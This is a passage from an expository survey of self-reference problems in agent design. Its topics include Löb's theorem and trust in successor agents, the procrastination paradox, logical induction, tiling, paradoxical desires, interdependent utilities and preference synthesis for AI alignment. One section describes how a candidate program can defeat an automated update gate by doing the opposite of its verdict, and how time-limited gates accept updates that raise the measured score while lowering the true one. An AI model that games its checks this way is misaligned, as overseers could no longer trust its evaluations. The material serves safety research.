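$$T\vdash\;\forall n:\;\Box_{T'}\varphi(n)\to\varphi(n)$$

In words, T proves that whenever T′ proves a statement φ about a number n, the statement is true. The numbers can stand for observations and actions. Fallenstein and Soares prove that the robot can then approve the successor if T correctly describes the effects of the change and the new fallback is at least as good as the old one.

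Ideally, T′ would be the same theory as T, but then Löb's theorem applies. Let φ be the claim that putting a brass screw in tray 3 is at least as good as standing still. The robot can prove "if my successor proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. So it could approve in advance only decisions it can justify itself, one by one, which defeats the purpose of delegating them. If the designers add the trust assumption to T as an axiom, T becomes inconsistent and proves everything, including that smashing the camera is at least as good as standing still.

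Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The robot can still check a particular proof that the successor hands over, but it can't approve in advance everything that an equally strong successor may prove.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that doing so is better than carrying on unchanged. The machine can't prove that a successor using the same theory is trustworthy. It also has trouble proving that any action is strictly better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" that the best possible policy is acceptable and then happen to follow it.

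### The button that nobody presses

If an agent did have the trust assumption, it could talk itself out of doing anything. Suppose its only goal is that someone presses a certain button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or leave it to the next day's version, which runs the same program. It reasons:

1. Suppose I don't press the button today.
2. Tomorrow's version will either press it or have proved that the button will get pressed even if it doesn't press it tomorrow.
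3. What tomorrow's version proves is true.
4. Either way, the button gets pressed, so I don't need to press it today.

The next day's version reasons the same way and also waits. No version ever presses the button, although every version has "proved" that one will. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

The reasoning is sound if there is a deadline. If the button stops working after Friday, Friday's version has no successor to rely on and presses it, so Thursday's version was right to wait. Without a last day, each version relies on the next one's proof, and none of the proofs rests on an actual press. Unlike the earlier agent whose reward rose the longer it waited to press, this one could achieve its goal completely by pressing the button on the first day. The infinite future alone therefore doesn't explain its failure. It rejects this perfect option because it trusts its successors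 too readily.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, does press the button. It can't carry out step 3, so it finds no proof that waiting is acceptable and follows its fallback policy of pressing. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC. Any method that lets an agent trust its successors has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

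### Weaker successors and limited trust

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give each version of the agent a different theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to ZFC and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Each version is also logically weaker than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

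Fallenstein found a better sequence of theories, one that never runs out. All the theories prove only true sentences, but each can prove the next one reliable only for claims that something holds at every step, where a computer can check any single step. "The robot never destroys the workshop" can be such a claim, but "somebody eventually presses the button" is not, because no finite record of failures to press would refute it.

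To use this result for ordinary choices, Fallenstein and Soares discount later utility, so that utility far enough in the future hardly counts. The claim that a new action is at least as good as the fallback then takes the required form. For every pair of cut-off points, one for each action, the new action's total utility, assuming perfect results after its cut-off, must be at least as high as the fallback's total up to its own cut-off. Such an agent can justify any number of rewrites. Discounting also means that the agent loses utility by putting off pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares still think that finding a fully satisfying solution is an open problem.

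Fallenstein and Soares's agents can be uncertain about which environment they are in, but they reason about successors by proof. Fallenstein and Soares admit that this is unrealistic and argue that similar problems will probably appear elsewhere. They cite a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle. The procrastination paradox still arose in that system, in almost the same form.

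### Trust in degrees

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so an agent can think it likely that its future beliefs will be accurate without already accepting each of them.

Ordinary probability theory is not enough here, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that sets prices for logical sentences each day, as if a share in a sentence paid $1 if the sentence turned out to be true. It uses these prices as its probabilities. The main requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

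Suppose an efficient program keeps printing theorems whose proofs are very long. If the inductor priced them well below $1, a trader could profit by buying them and waiting for the proofs. The inductor therefore learns to price them near $1 long before anyone has proved them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares this to the mathematician Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

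The inductor can also assign prices to sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true exactly when today's price for it is below 0.5. A price below 0.5 would make the sentence true and a price above 0.5 would make it false, so the price converges to 0.5, much as the reflective oracle's answer to the liar machine settles at one half.

To trust itself over time, the inductor should believe a sentence φ with probability at least p if it learns that it will later give φ a probability above p. This can't hold exactly. Let φ be "my later probability for φ will be below p". If the inductor learns that its later probability will be above p, it knows that φ is false. The theorem therefore gives the inductor a slightly blurred view of its later beliefs:

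$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_\delta(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi)>p)\big]\;\gtrsim\;p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi)>p)\big]$$

Here 𝔼ₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}$ is its probability on a later day f(n), and 𝟏(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is a soft test of whether the later probability exceeds p. Its value rises from 0 to 1 as that probability rises from p to p + δ. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.02, a later probability of 0.96 gives a value of 0.5. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

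Apart from the blurring, if the inductor learns that it will be more than 95% sure of φ, it becomes at least about 95% sure now, even if it currently thinks φ is unlikely. By Löb's theorem, a proof system can't trust its own proofs in the corresponding way, except for sentences it already proves.

This is stronger than expecting one's beliefs not to rise or fall on average. A reasoner might give φ a probability of 0.5 and expect that it will later be certain of φ exactly when φ is false. Its expected future probability for φ is still 0.5, but it has no reason to trust its later self.

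The result is of limited use to a robot that wants to approve a successor, because it holds only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and concerns later stages of the same inductor rather than a new design. Logical inductors also don't choose actions. It is unclear whether they have good beliefs about events they know to be logically impossible, so the five-and-ten problem remains unsolved.

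### Recent work on successors

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change its later choices. They call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (Wei Dai, 2009), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Such an agent has less need to rewrite itself to make its promises credible. The robot that wanted Alice to repair its arm had to add a penalty for breaking its promise, but an updateless robot would keep its promise without one if Alice could predict its behaviour.

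In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at once, and Demski and colleagues easily show that it has no reason to modify itself. But we learn little about trust from this result, because the agent makes only one decision. In a more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the other press is red with probability above 2/3, it prefers red, although two green presses would be better. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself, so the theorem has to assume that these coordination failures don't arise.

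The main theorem also assumes that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it came to do it. A robot that solders its circuits so that it will turn right tomorrow must expect the same result as one that only pretends to solder and turns right anyway. Soldering is worthwhile only if turning right is better than what the robot would otherwise choose tomorrow, so a robot that expects to make the best choice tomorrow has no reason to solder.

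The robot must expect a result at least as good as if it already knew the best action, though it doesn't need to know which action it will choose tomorrow. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it nearly defeats the purpose. They also allow each modification to change only a single choice. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the foresight requirement. If the robot underestimates the value of its later choice by at most 0.01, no modification can look more than 0.01 better than leaving itself alone. The error doesn't grow during the proof, but the robot can trust itself fully only if the error shrinks to zero as the robot learns.

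Demski and colleagues would like to base the theorem on logical induction, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They made an attempt with Martín Soto in 2023, but they don't consider the resulting version very good, and they didn't get a tiling theorem.

Other recent work replaces the proof with an automated gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept exactly the updates that are improvements. Suppose the present program prints 0, and a program is better if it prints 1. A candidate can run the gate on its own text, then print 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong in both cases, because it either accepts a program that is no better or rejects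 an improvement.

The result also applies to a gate that tosses coins, even one allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. The result still allows a cautious gate that never approves a bad update but rejects some good ones. An agent limited to ZFC is cautious in much the same way when it refuses successors that would have been safe.

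Designers can avoid the impossibility by limiting what the gate has to check. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period instead of a full proof. Moser and colleagues show that if a gate runs a limited number of candidates for a limited time, and "improvement" means a better score within that time, it can find an improvement whenever one exists. But they also construct a chain of updates in which every update raises the time-limited score and lowers the true one. A gate that runs programs for only 66 steps, for example, would miss the fault in the earlier program that stops working at step 67.

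## Desires about desires: preferences with no consistent satisfaction

A program that learns a gate's verdict on it can defeat the gate by doing the opposite. Two people's desires alone can create a similar loop.

*Paradoxical Desires* (Jerzak, 2018) begins with an everyday case in which a diner most wants to eat wherever the rest of the group most wants to eat, and the rest most want to eat wherever that diner most wants to eat. These desires are consistent if everyone's wish amounts to noodles, and equally consistent if everyone's wish amounts to pizza, so they don't determine a restaurant.

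With Mal and Ben, nothing fits. Mal wants above all that Ben doesn't get what he most wants. Ben wants above all that Mal gets what she most wants. Let m stand for "Mal gets what she most wants" and b for "Ben gets what he most wants". Then

$$\begin{aligned}
m&\leftrightarrow\neg b &&\text{(because of what Mal wants)}\\
b&\leftrightarrow m &&\text{(because of what Ben wants)}\\
b&\leftrightarrow\neg b &&\text{(from the first two lines)}
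\end{aligned}$$

The arrow means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not", so Ben gets what he wants exactly if he doesn't.

This is worse than having conflicting desires, such as wanting a third glass of wine and wanting no hangover. Mal's and Ben's desires each make sense on their own. For example, Mal would get what she wants if Ben wanted a beer and the bar had run out. The contradiction is in what happens when both people have these desires.

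Pruss (2009) had published nearly the same paradox on a blog nine years earlier, about two people, Malefa and Bonnie, with one desire each. His assumptions included that two people can have these desires at the same time, and that a desire is satisfied exactly when what is desired is the case. Anyone who accepts both assumptions has to change the logic, as Jerzak argues we should.

### Denying the case, or the link to satisfaction

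People seem to have desires about whether others get what they want. A parent, for example, may want to give a daughter whatever she most wants for her birthday, without knowing what it is. Jerzak also imagines watching Mal, who swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. Today Ben wants ice cream, so she keeps him from getting it. If he wanted macaroons, she would keep him from getting those instead. An observer who thought Mal merely wanted Ben to have no ice cream would predict her behaviour badly.

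A subtler objection is that each desire is possible on its own, but the two cannot exist together. Suppose Ben at first wants his friend Monika to get a job, which makes Mal's desire unproblematic. Then he forgets Monika and starts to wish Mal well. If the objection is right, either Mal now loses her desire, though nothing about her has changed, or something prevents Ben from forming his. Many philosophers accept that what we can think about depends partly on our surroundings. For instance, someone who has only ever encountered water has no thoughts about a different liquid that looks just like it. The lack of any contact with the other liquid explains that case, but Jerzak can find no comparable explanation for Mal and Ben.

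The link between desire and satisfaction is easier to doubt. John wants to drink a beer, gets a poisoned one, drinks it and dies. He drank a beer, yet he hardly got what he wanted. Shaw (2019) argues in *Desire and Satisfaction* that there are several distinct concepts of satisfaction, which may be why we are inclined both to say that John's desire was satisfied and to deny it.

Jerzak therefore relies on the link only for a person's strongest desire. If John complains about the poison, then his strongest desire was for a beer that wouldn't kill him, not just for a beer. If someone still doubts the link, Jerzak can restate the paradox in terms of desires that merely seem satisfied, and the derivation works as before.

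A person's "strongest" desire here means one whose content includes everything else the person wants, which makes the case rarer than it sounds. If Mal also wants lunch, her strongest desire is to have lunch *and* see Ben frustrated. The paradox then arises only if she gets lunch, because otherwise neither of them gets what they most want and there is no contradiction.

### A gap between satisfied and unsatisfied

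Jerzak himself holds that it is indeterminate who gets what they want. Neither "Ben gets what he wants" nor its negation is true or false. The first two lines of the derivation remain true, though they need a more complicated "if and only if" than the usual one. He gives up a familiar form of proof, in which one assumes a claim, derives a contradiction and concludes that the claim is false. That last step is unsafe when the claim may be indeterminate.

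Jerzak's main reason is that the same repair works for the Liar paradox. In one version of the paradox, the upper of two sentences reads "The sentence below is not true" and the lower one reads "The sentence above is true". These sentences have the same structure as Mal's and Ben's desires. People who keep ordinary logic usually block the Liar by restricting a principle about truth, but this doesn't help with desires. If "beer" had meant "red wine", different sentences would be true, but a wine drinker would still want wine. Defenders of ordinary logic therefore need separate solutions for truth and desire, while Jerzak can use the same one for both.

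The most serious objection is that a desire can be about the indeterminacy itself. Suppose Mal wants Ben not to *determinately* get what he wants. If Ben's satisfaction is indeterminate, then he doesn't determinately get what he wants, so Mal gets what she wants. But then Ben does too, so his satisfaction isn't indeterminate after all. A defender has to reply that it can also be indeterminate whether something is determinate, and must be ready to repeat this reply for every stronger version of the desire. Jerzak argues against denying the satisfaction principle partly because doing so leads to new paradoxes of this kind, so it seems fair to hold his own solution to the same standard.

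A utility maximiser has a more practical difficulty, because it needs a number for each outcome and a gap doesn't provide one.

### Wanting to be badly off

A paradox can arise with only one person if desires determine how well that person's life goes. According to preferentism, a theory of welfare, a life goes better the more the person gets what they want. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) examines a version in which a person's welfare at a given moment is the total strength of their satisfied desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones.

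Suppose someone wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, and most of these desires are frustrated, so together they contribute −6 to the person's welfare. They also have a desire of strength 10 to be badly off, meaning to have welfare below zero. If this desire is satisfied, their welfare is −6 + 10 = 4, which is not below zero, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, their welfare is −6 − 10 = −16, which is below zero, so the desire is satisfied.

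Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the theory against the desire to be badly off and other awkward desires. Skow reports Heathwood's point that a similar paradox arises without any theory of welfare, for a person whose only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied. The obvious solution is that nobody can have such a desire, and a preferentist could say the same about the desire to be badly off.

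Skow builds the best case he can for this answer. On one account, to have a desire is to be disposed to bring about some possible worlds rather than others, so if worlds can't be consistently sorted into wanted and unwanted, there is no desire. A man who has paid a hypnotist to implant the desire may sincerely believe he has it, but he would be wrong. Perhaps he really wants his ordinary desires to be frustrated.

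This has odd consequences. Suppose someone has a desire of strength 20 to eat peanuts, which they are satisfying, and a desire of strength 10 to be badly off. Their welfare is 10, and there is no inconsistency. As they eat, the desire for peanuts weakens. Once its strength drops below 10, the paradox appears, so the desire to be badly off would have to vanish or turn into some other desire, even though the person notices only that they want peanuts less.

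Skow also describes a self-loathing man in a bar who fully understands what welfare is and wants his own to be negative. It is hard to deny that he has this desire. It is even harder to deny the desires of two people, A and B, where A wants B to be well off and B wants A to be badly off. Both desires seem ordinary, yet if they are the only ones A and B have, preferentism makes the pair inconsistent too.

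Skow's solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Let W be the person's welfare and let M be the highest it can go, with −M the lowest. In the simplest version, the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M. Then

$$W=-6+10\left(-\frac{W}{M}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{-6M}{M+10}$$

With M = 20, welfare is −4. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the original −6, so there is no contradiction. The satisfaction of this desire falls as welfare rises. As long as it falls without jumps, even if not in a straight line, the two sides of the equation must be equal at some level of welfare.

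Many desires seem to be satisfied by degrees. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has presumably got some of what they wanted. But the solution fails for a sharp cut-off desire, which is completely satisfied if welfare is negative and not satisfied at all otherwise. Skow replies that nobody can have such a desire. People may think they do because only bad news about their lives would have made them feel satisfied, but feeling satisfied is different from having a desire satisfied. So Skow also denies that a certain desire is possible, though it is much less familiar than wanting to be badly off.

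### A bonus for acting irrationally

People can also create a loop when they choose. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) describes a puzzle in which Adam may take either one box containing $10 or two such boxes. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally.

Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam considers it in order to earn the $100 bonus for choosing irrationally. But if taking one box earns him $100, it is the rational choice, and he gets no bonus. Taking two boxes must then be the irrational choice, but the same argument applies to it. Whatever Adam chooses, he will regret it at once. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if that is the rational thing to do, he loses the bonus too.

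Gaifman concludes that Adam should ignore the promise and take $20. The promise still has meaning for an onlooker, who can check whether Adam was irrational once he has chosen. If Adam took one box on a whim, he would get the $100. But he can't use the promise as a reason. Gaifman compares this to a remark by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Anyone else can say "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore doesn't believe it", but Moore would be incoherent if he said it.

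A second case involves advice. Clive asks Eve for a loan of $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Not lending is worth 0 to Eve. Lending is worth 13 if Clive keeps his promise, 7 if he returns only the $1,000 and −16 if the money is lost. Eve assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Cassandra, a successful forecaster, assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway.

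Eve gives Cassandra's probabilities a weight of 80% and her own 20%. Lending then has an expected value of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra wrong about Eve, which would lower the weight to, say, 70%. At that weight, lending has an expected value of 0.36, so Eve should lend. But lending would prove Cassandra right and raise the weight again. Gaifman answers that Eve can't use an expert's advice to make a choice and also use that choice as evidence about the expert, so she should leave the weight at 80% and refuse.

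He generalises this into an acyclicity principle. The reasons for choosing an option may refer to the available options, but not in any essential way to the act of choosing between them. He makes an exception for signalling, as when someone meets a friend at the airport purely so that the friend will know they chose to come.

It follows that agents deciding what to do shouldn't estimate how likely they are to choose each option, and should treat their choice as independent of any fact it can't affect. Joint AIXI breaks the second rule when it presses button B on the grounds that pressing B is evidence of a rich universe. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem also breaks this rule, since it depends on the agent taking the five. Self-AIXI may predict its later actions, because Gaifman lets agents reason freely about their past and future choices.

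Gaifman argues for the principle on grounds of coherence, not just as a cure for paradoxes. Although I can try to help a friend, I can't try to have an intention merely in order to have it. He doesn't yet have a formal version, though, and a machine would need a test for whether a proof depends on the machine's own present choice. The principle doesn't help with Mal and Ben, because their problem is what would satisfy them, not their reasons for acting.

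### Solving for satisfaction

Skow's idea that desires can be satisfied to a degree gives a consistent solution for Mal and Ben. Let m and b now be numbers from 0 (not satisfied at all) to 1 (fully satisfied). Mal's desire gives m = 1 − b and Ben's gives b = m, so the only solution is m = b = 1/2. For the diners, the two numbers only have to equal each other, so any shared value from 0 to 1 is a solution.

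A solution of this kind is a fixed point, since putting the numbers into the equations returns the same numbers. Economists use similar equations for people who care about each other's welfare. Suppose two friends have

$$u_1=0.6+0.5\,u_2,\qquad u_2=0.2+0.5\,u_1$$

where 0.6 and 0.2 are what each gets from their own life, and 0.5 is the weight each gives to the other's utility. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = 0.7 + 0.25u₁, so u₁ is about 0.93 and u₂ about 0.67.

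The friends could also get there step by step. If they start at 0.6 and 0.2 and each adjusts for the other's latest utility, they move to 0.7 and 0.5, then to 0.85 and 0.55, then to about 0.88 and 0.63. Each friend's correction is half the size of the other's previous one, so the corrections shrink towards zero.

With general weights w₁ and w₂, and with c₁ and c₂ for what each gets from their own life, the solution for the first friend is

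$$u_1=\frac{c_1+w_1c_2}{1-w_1w_2}$$

The product of the weights therefore matters more than either weight alone. The table keeps 0.6 and 0.2 and varies only the weights.

| Weights w₁ and w₂ | Product | Solution for u₁ and u₂ | Step-by-step adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.93 and 0.67 | Settles |
| 2 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 and 0.95 | Settles |
| 2 and −2 | −4 | 0.2 and −0.2 | Swings ever more widely |
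| 1 and 1 | 1 | None | Grows without limit |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.33 and −0.47 | Grows without limit |

The last row has exactly one solution, but it is perverse. Both friends have something good in their own lives and care a great deal about each other, yet both utilities are negative. If the first friend's life improves from 0.6 to 0.9, their utilities fall to −0.43 and −0.67. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) quotes an explanation by the economist David Pearce. If one friend loses 1 unit, the other loses 2 in sympathy, the first then loses another 4, and so on without end. The equations still have a solution, but it doesn't describe where this process leads.

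*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) separates several conditions that are easily confused. If the product of the weights is below 1, improving a person's life raises that person's own utility, as it should. Step-by-step adjustment settles only if the product is also above −1. A stricter condition requires each weight to lie between −1 and 1.

Mal and Ben are exactly on the boundary of convergence, because their weights, −1 and 1, have a product of −1. Satisfaction of one half each is consistent, but if they start anywhere else and keep reassessing, they go round in a circle. If both start fully satisfied, Mal drops to 0, then Ben drops to 0, then Mal returns to 1, then Ben returns to 1, and the cycle repeats. With slightly milder feelings, such as weights of −0.9 and 0.9, they would spiral in to a solution.

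### General conditions

Equations that are nonlinear or involve more people can fail in more ways. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the other's, the equations have two solutions, with both utilities at 0 or both at 1. Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if every combination of actions gives exactly one solution and if reassessment shrinks any very large utilities. In a coherent system, people's utilities ultimately depend only on everyone's actions, so the references to one another's utilities can be eliminated.

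One sufficient condition is that the system is a contraction, meaning that each reassessment shrinks any difference in the assumed utilities by at least some fixed proportion. Another is that utilities are bounded and nobody's concern leads back to themselves. If Ann cares about Bill, Bill about Carol, and Carol only about her garden, we can work out Carol's utility first, then Bill's, then Ann's. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies well-behaved systems with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. Roughly, after a suitable rescaling, if everyone else's utility changes by one unit, a person's own utility must change by less than one unit.

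The words "by at least some fixed proportion" are necessary. Heifetz and his co-authors construct two people who each give the other a weight that is always below 1 but approaches 1 as the other gets happier. For some actions there is no solution, because each person's utility would have to be higher than the other's.

Coherence is also more restrictive than it looks. Ray and Vohra consider people who affect one another only through their utilities. They assume the system is continuous and coherent, including for every subgroup when the others' utilities are held fixed. They prove that every equilibrium is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, whether the people love or hate each other. But the prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperating, so a system of this kind that represents it must lack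 coherence or continuity.

### A rule with a jump

Suppose a designer gives a robot this rule: its utility is 1 if its utility is below one half, and otherwise 0. If its utility is 0, the rule returns 1, and if its utility is 1, the rule returns 0. Values in between don't work either, because the rule never returns them, so it has no fixed point.

The rule has no fixed point because it jumps. Any continuous rule that turns numbers from 0 to 1 into numbers from 0 to 1 has a fixed point, because its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. If the designer replaces the jump with a steep slope, from 1 at 0.49 down to 0 at 0.51, the fixed point is 0.5. A reflective oracle's random answers also make a fixed point possible.

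The smooth rule is consistent but very sensitive to small errors. Near the fixed point, an error of 0.001 in the assumed utility changes the result by 0.05, so a robot that tried to find its utility by reassessing it repeatedly would bounce between the extremes. Reversing the original rule, so that utility is 1 if it is above one half and 0 otherwise, creates the diners' problem instead, because 0 and 1 are both fixed points.

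Skow could say that nobody has a desire with such a sharp cut-off. A designer who has written the cut-off into code can't say this, because the rule exists even though it fails to define a utility function. A preference that changes its own weight can also fail to define one.

### Choosing what to want

We have assumed so far that desires stay fixed. An agent that can choose its own preferences needs some standard for choosing them, presumably a preference about preferences. It may then want to choose that standard too, which requires a still higher-order preference, and so on without end.

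*Universal recursive preference structures* (Pivato, 2024) avoids an endless list by describing an agent in terms of types. A type is a way the agent could be, and each type comes with a ranking of pairs, each made up of a type and an outcome. The ranking therefore covers both what the agent gets and what the agent is like. Pivato calls this a recursive preference structure.

In Pivato's example, Scott prefers scotch to bourbon and Bob prefers bourbon to scotch. We can also sensibly ask whether it is better to be Scott with a bourbon or Bob with a scotch. A full ranking, from best to worst, might be Scott with scotch, Bob with bourbon, Bob with scotch, and Scott with bourbon.

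A pair is recursively optimal if an agent of that type ranks no other pair higher. There may be several such pairs. If Scott likes being Scott with scotch best, and Bob likes being Bob with bourbon best, both pairs are recursively optimal. There may also be none. If Scott would most like to be Bob with a bourbon, and Bob would most like to be Scott with a scotch, an agent free to choose its type would keep switching, even though these rankings, unlike the desires of Mal and Ben, contain no contradiction.

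Fixed points help here too. Suppose types differ only in their fondness for scotch, from 0 to 1, and an agent with fondness t would ideally have a fondness of 0.2 + 0.5t. An agent at 0.8 would like to be at 0.6, while an agent at 0.4 wants to stay there, so 0.4 is a fixed point. Any continuous rule that assigns each fondness an ideal fondness on this scale has at least one fixed point. The case of Scott and Bob can lack one because there are no types between them.

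There are always more possible rankings than types, so there are always some preferences an agent cannot adopt. Two types and two outcomes make four type-outcome pairs, which an agent can rank in 24 ways without ties, and adding types makes the shortfall worse. Even infinitely many types are too few. Pivato therefore allows only continuous rankings, in which, roughly, a pair preferred to another stays preferred after a small enough change to either. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared or out of consideration.

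With this restriction and some technical conditions on the outcomes, he proves that a universal structure exists. It has exactly one type for every permitted ranking, and every other recursive preference structure over the same outcomes maps into it in exactly one way. Even with only two outcomes, it has as many types as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

The theorem shows that an agent with preferences about its own preferences can be well defined without an infinite list of higher orders, but it doesn't determine which preferences the agent should have. If Scott and Bob are each content to be themselves, both of their pairs remain optimal in the universal structure, and the agent still has no neutral ranking for choosing between them.

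## Turning a person's self-referential preferences into a utility function

A machine built to serve a real person has to work with that person's actual preferences, including muddled preferences about preferences. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for combining one person's preferences at a given time into a single utility function. In a podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), he discussed the plan and its weak points, and gave it roughly a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

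### Partial preferences and their weights

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. A woman who always orders tea may prefer tea, or she may prefer coffee and choose badly. Armstrong had earlier co-written a proof that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how rational the person is.

He therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect, such as going to the cinema with a friend or without one. Its weight measures how strongly the person feels about it.

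People have never thought about most situations, so the AI has to ask hypothetical questions, and a question can create the preference it is meant to uncover. In an earlier post, *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines someone with no view on liposuction, who comes to oppose it if the description starts with "lazy people can cheat by" but accepts it if the description starts with "efficient people can optimise by". The agenda allows only short questions that barely disturb the person's state of mind.

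The AI then extends each group of similar partial preferences to all possible situations, puts the results on a common scale, multiplies them by their weights and adds them up. Armstrong currently scales them so that the best outcome gets 1 and the average outcome 0, but he has found no method with all the desirable properties. Some partial preferences may also be circular. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast, which implies that Sydney is nicer than itself.

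*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to utility functions more generally, because some human values may not be comparable on a common scale. Armstrong chose a utility function mainly for its stability. He expects that without one, people's preferences would drift depending on the order in which choices come up.

Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. Suppose someone wants cake now with weight 6, wants to stay slim with weight 5, and has a meta-preference of weight 2 that short-term desires should count for less. If the meta-preference lowers the weight of the cake by 2, staying slim wins by 5 to 4. A meta-preference of weight 0.5 would leave the cake ahead by 5.5 to 5, so a higher-level preference doesn't automatically overrule a lower one.

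A meta-preference can have a larger effect than its weight suggests. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, and that has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter. This meta-preference has a modest weight but completely removes the robot's preferences about the conveyor belt. It can do so even though large amounts of utility depend on the belt, because it acts on the weights of those preferences, which are small.

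### Preferences that change their own weight

Suppose someone wants a simple moral system, and this wish adds to the weight of every simple preference. The wish is itself simple, so it also adds to its own weight. If its weight starts at 1 and the bonus is half its final weight w, then w = 1 + w/2, so w = 2. If the bonus equals the final weight, then w = 1 + w, which has no solution, and recalculating the weight repeatedly raises it without limit. The wish gains influence because it describes itself, even though the person cares about it no more than before.

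The meta-preference "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised" is simple too, so it undermines itself. In a mild version, it starts at 1 and the penalty is half its own weight:

$$w = 1-\frac{w}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{2}{3}$$

If the AI starts with a weight of 1 for the penalty and keeps recalculating, it gets 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, converging to 2/3. Another simple meta-preference that starts at 1, such as a wish to be consistent, also ends up at 2/3. If the penalty didn't apply to itself, its weight would stay at 1 and the other's would fall to 1/2. The self-reference causes no contradiction here, but it weakens the penalty by a third.

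An absolute version removes all weight from any simple meta-preference that has some. If its own weight is above 0, the rule sets it to 0. At 0 the rule has no force, so its weight returns to the initial value of 1, and no weight is consistent. The rule fails because the weight it assigns jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as the current weight rises above 0, much as the utility rule jumps at its sharp cut-off of one half. A penalty equal to the full weight is also severe, but it changes gradually, so w = 1 − w has the solution 1/2.

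### What the ordering rule excludes

Armstrong avoids these loops by ordering meta-preferences and letting each one refer only to those below it. The AI starts with the top meta-preference, whose weight no other can change, and works down, so it has already calculated every weight it needs at each step. The penalty on simple meta-preferences then applies only to those below it and keeps its weight of 1.

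The rule excludes any preference that applies to itself, refers upwards or belongs to a loop. Some of these are harmless, such as a wish that all one's preferences, including this one, stay open to revision. The order in which preferences are applied can also change the result. Suppose a wish for simple values has weight 6, a wish for complex values has weight 4, and each lowers the other by its own current weight, though never below 0. If the wish for simple values is applied first, the weights end at 6 and 0, but if the wish for complex values is applied first, both end at 2.

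| Method | Weight of simplicity | Weight of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity on top | 6 | 0 |
| Complexity on top | 2 | 4 |
| Average of the two orders | 4 | 2 |

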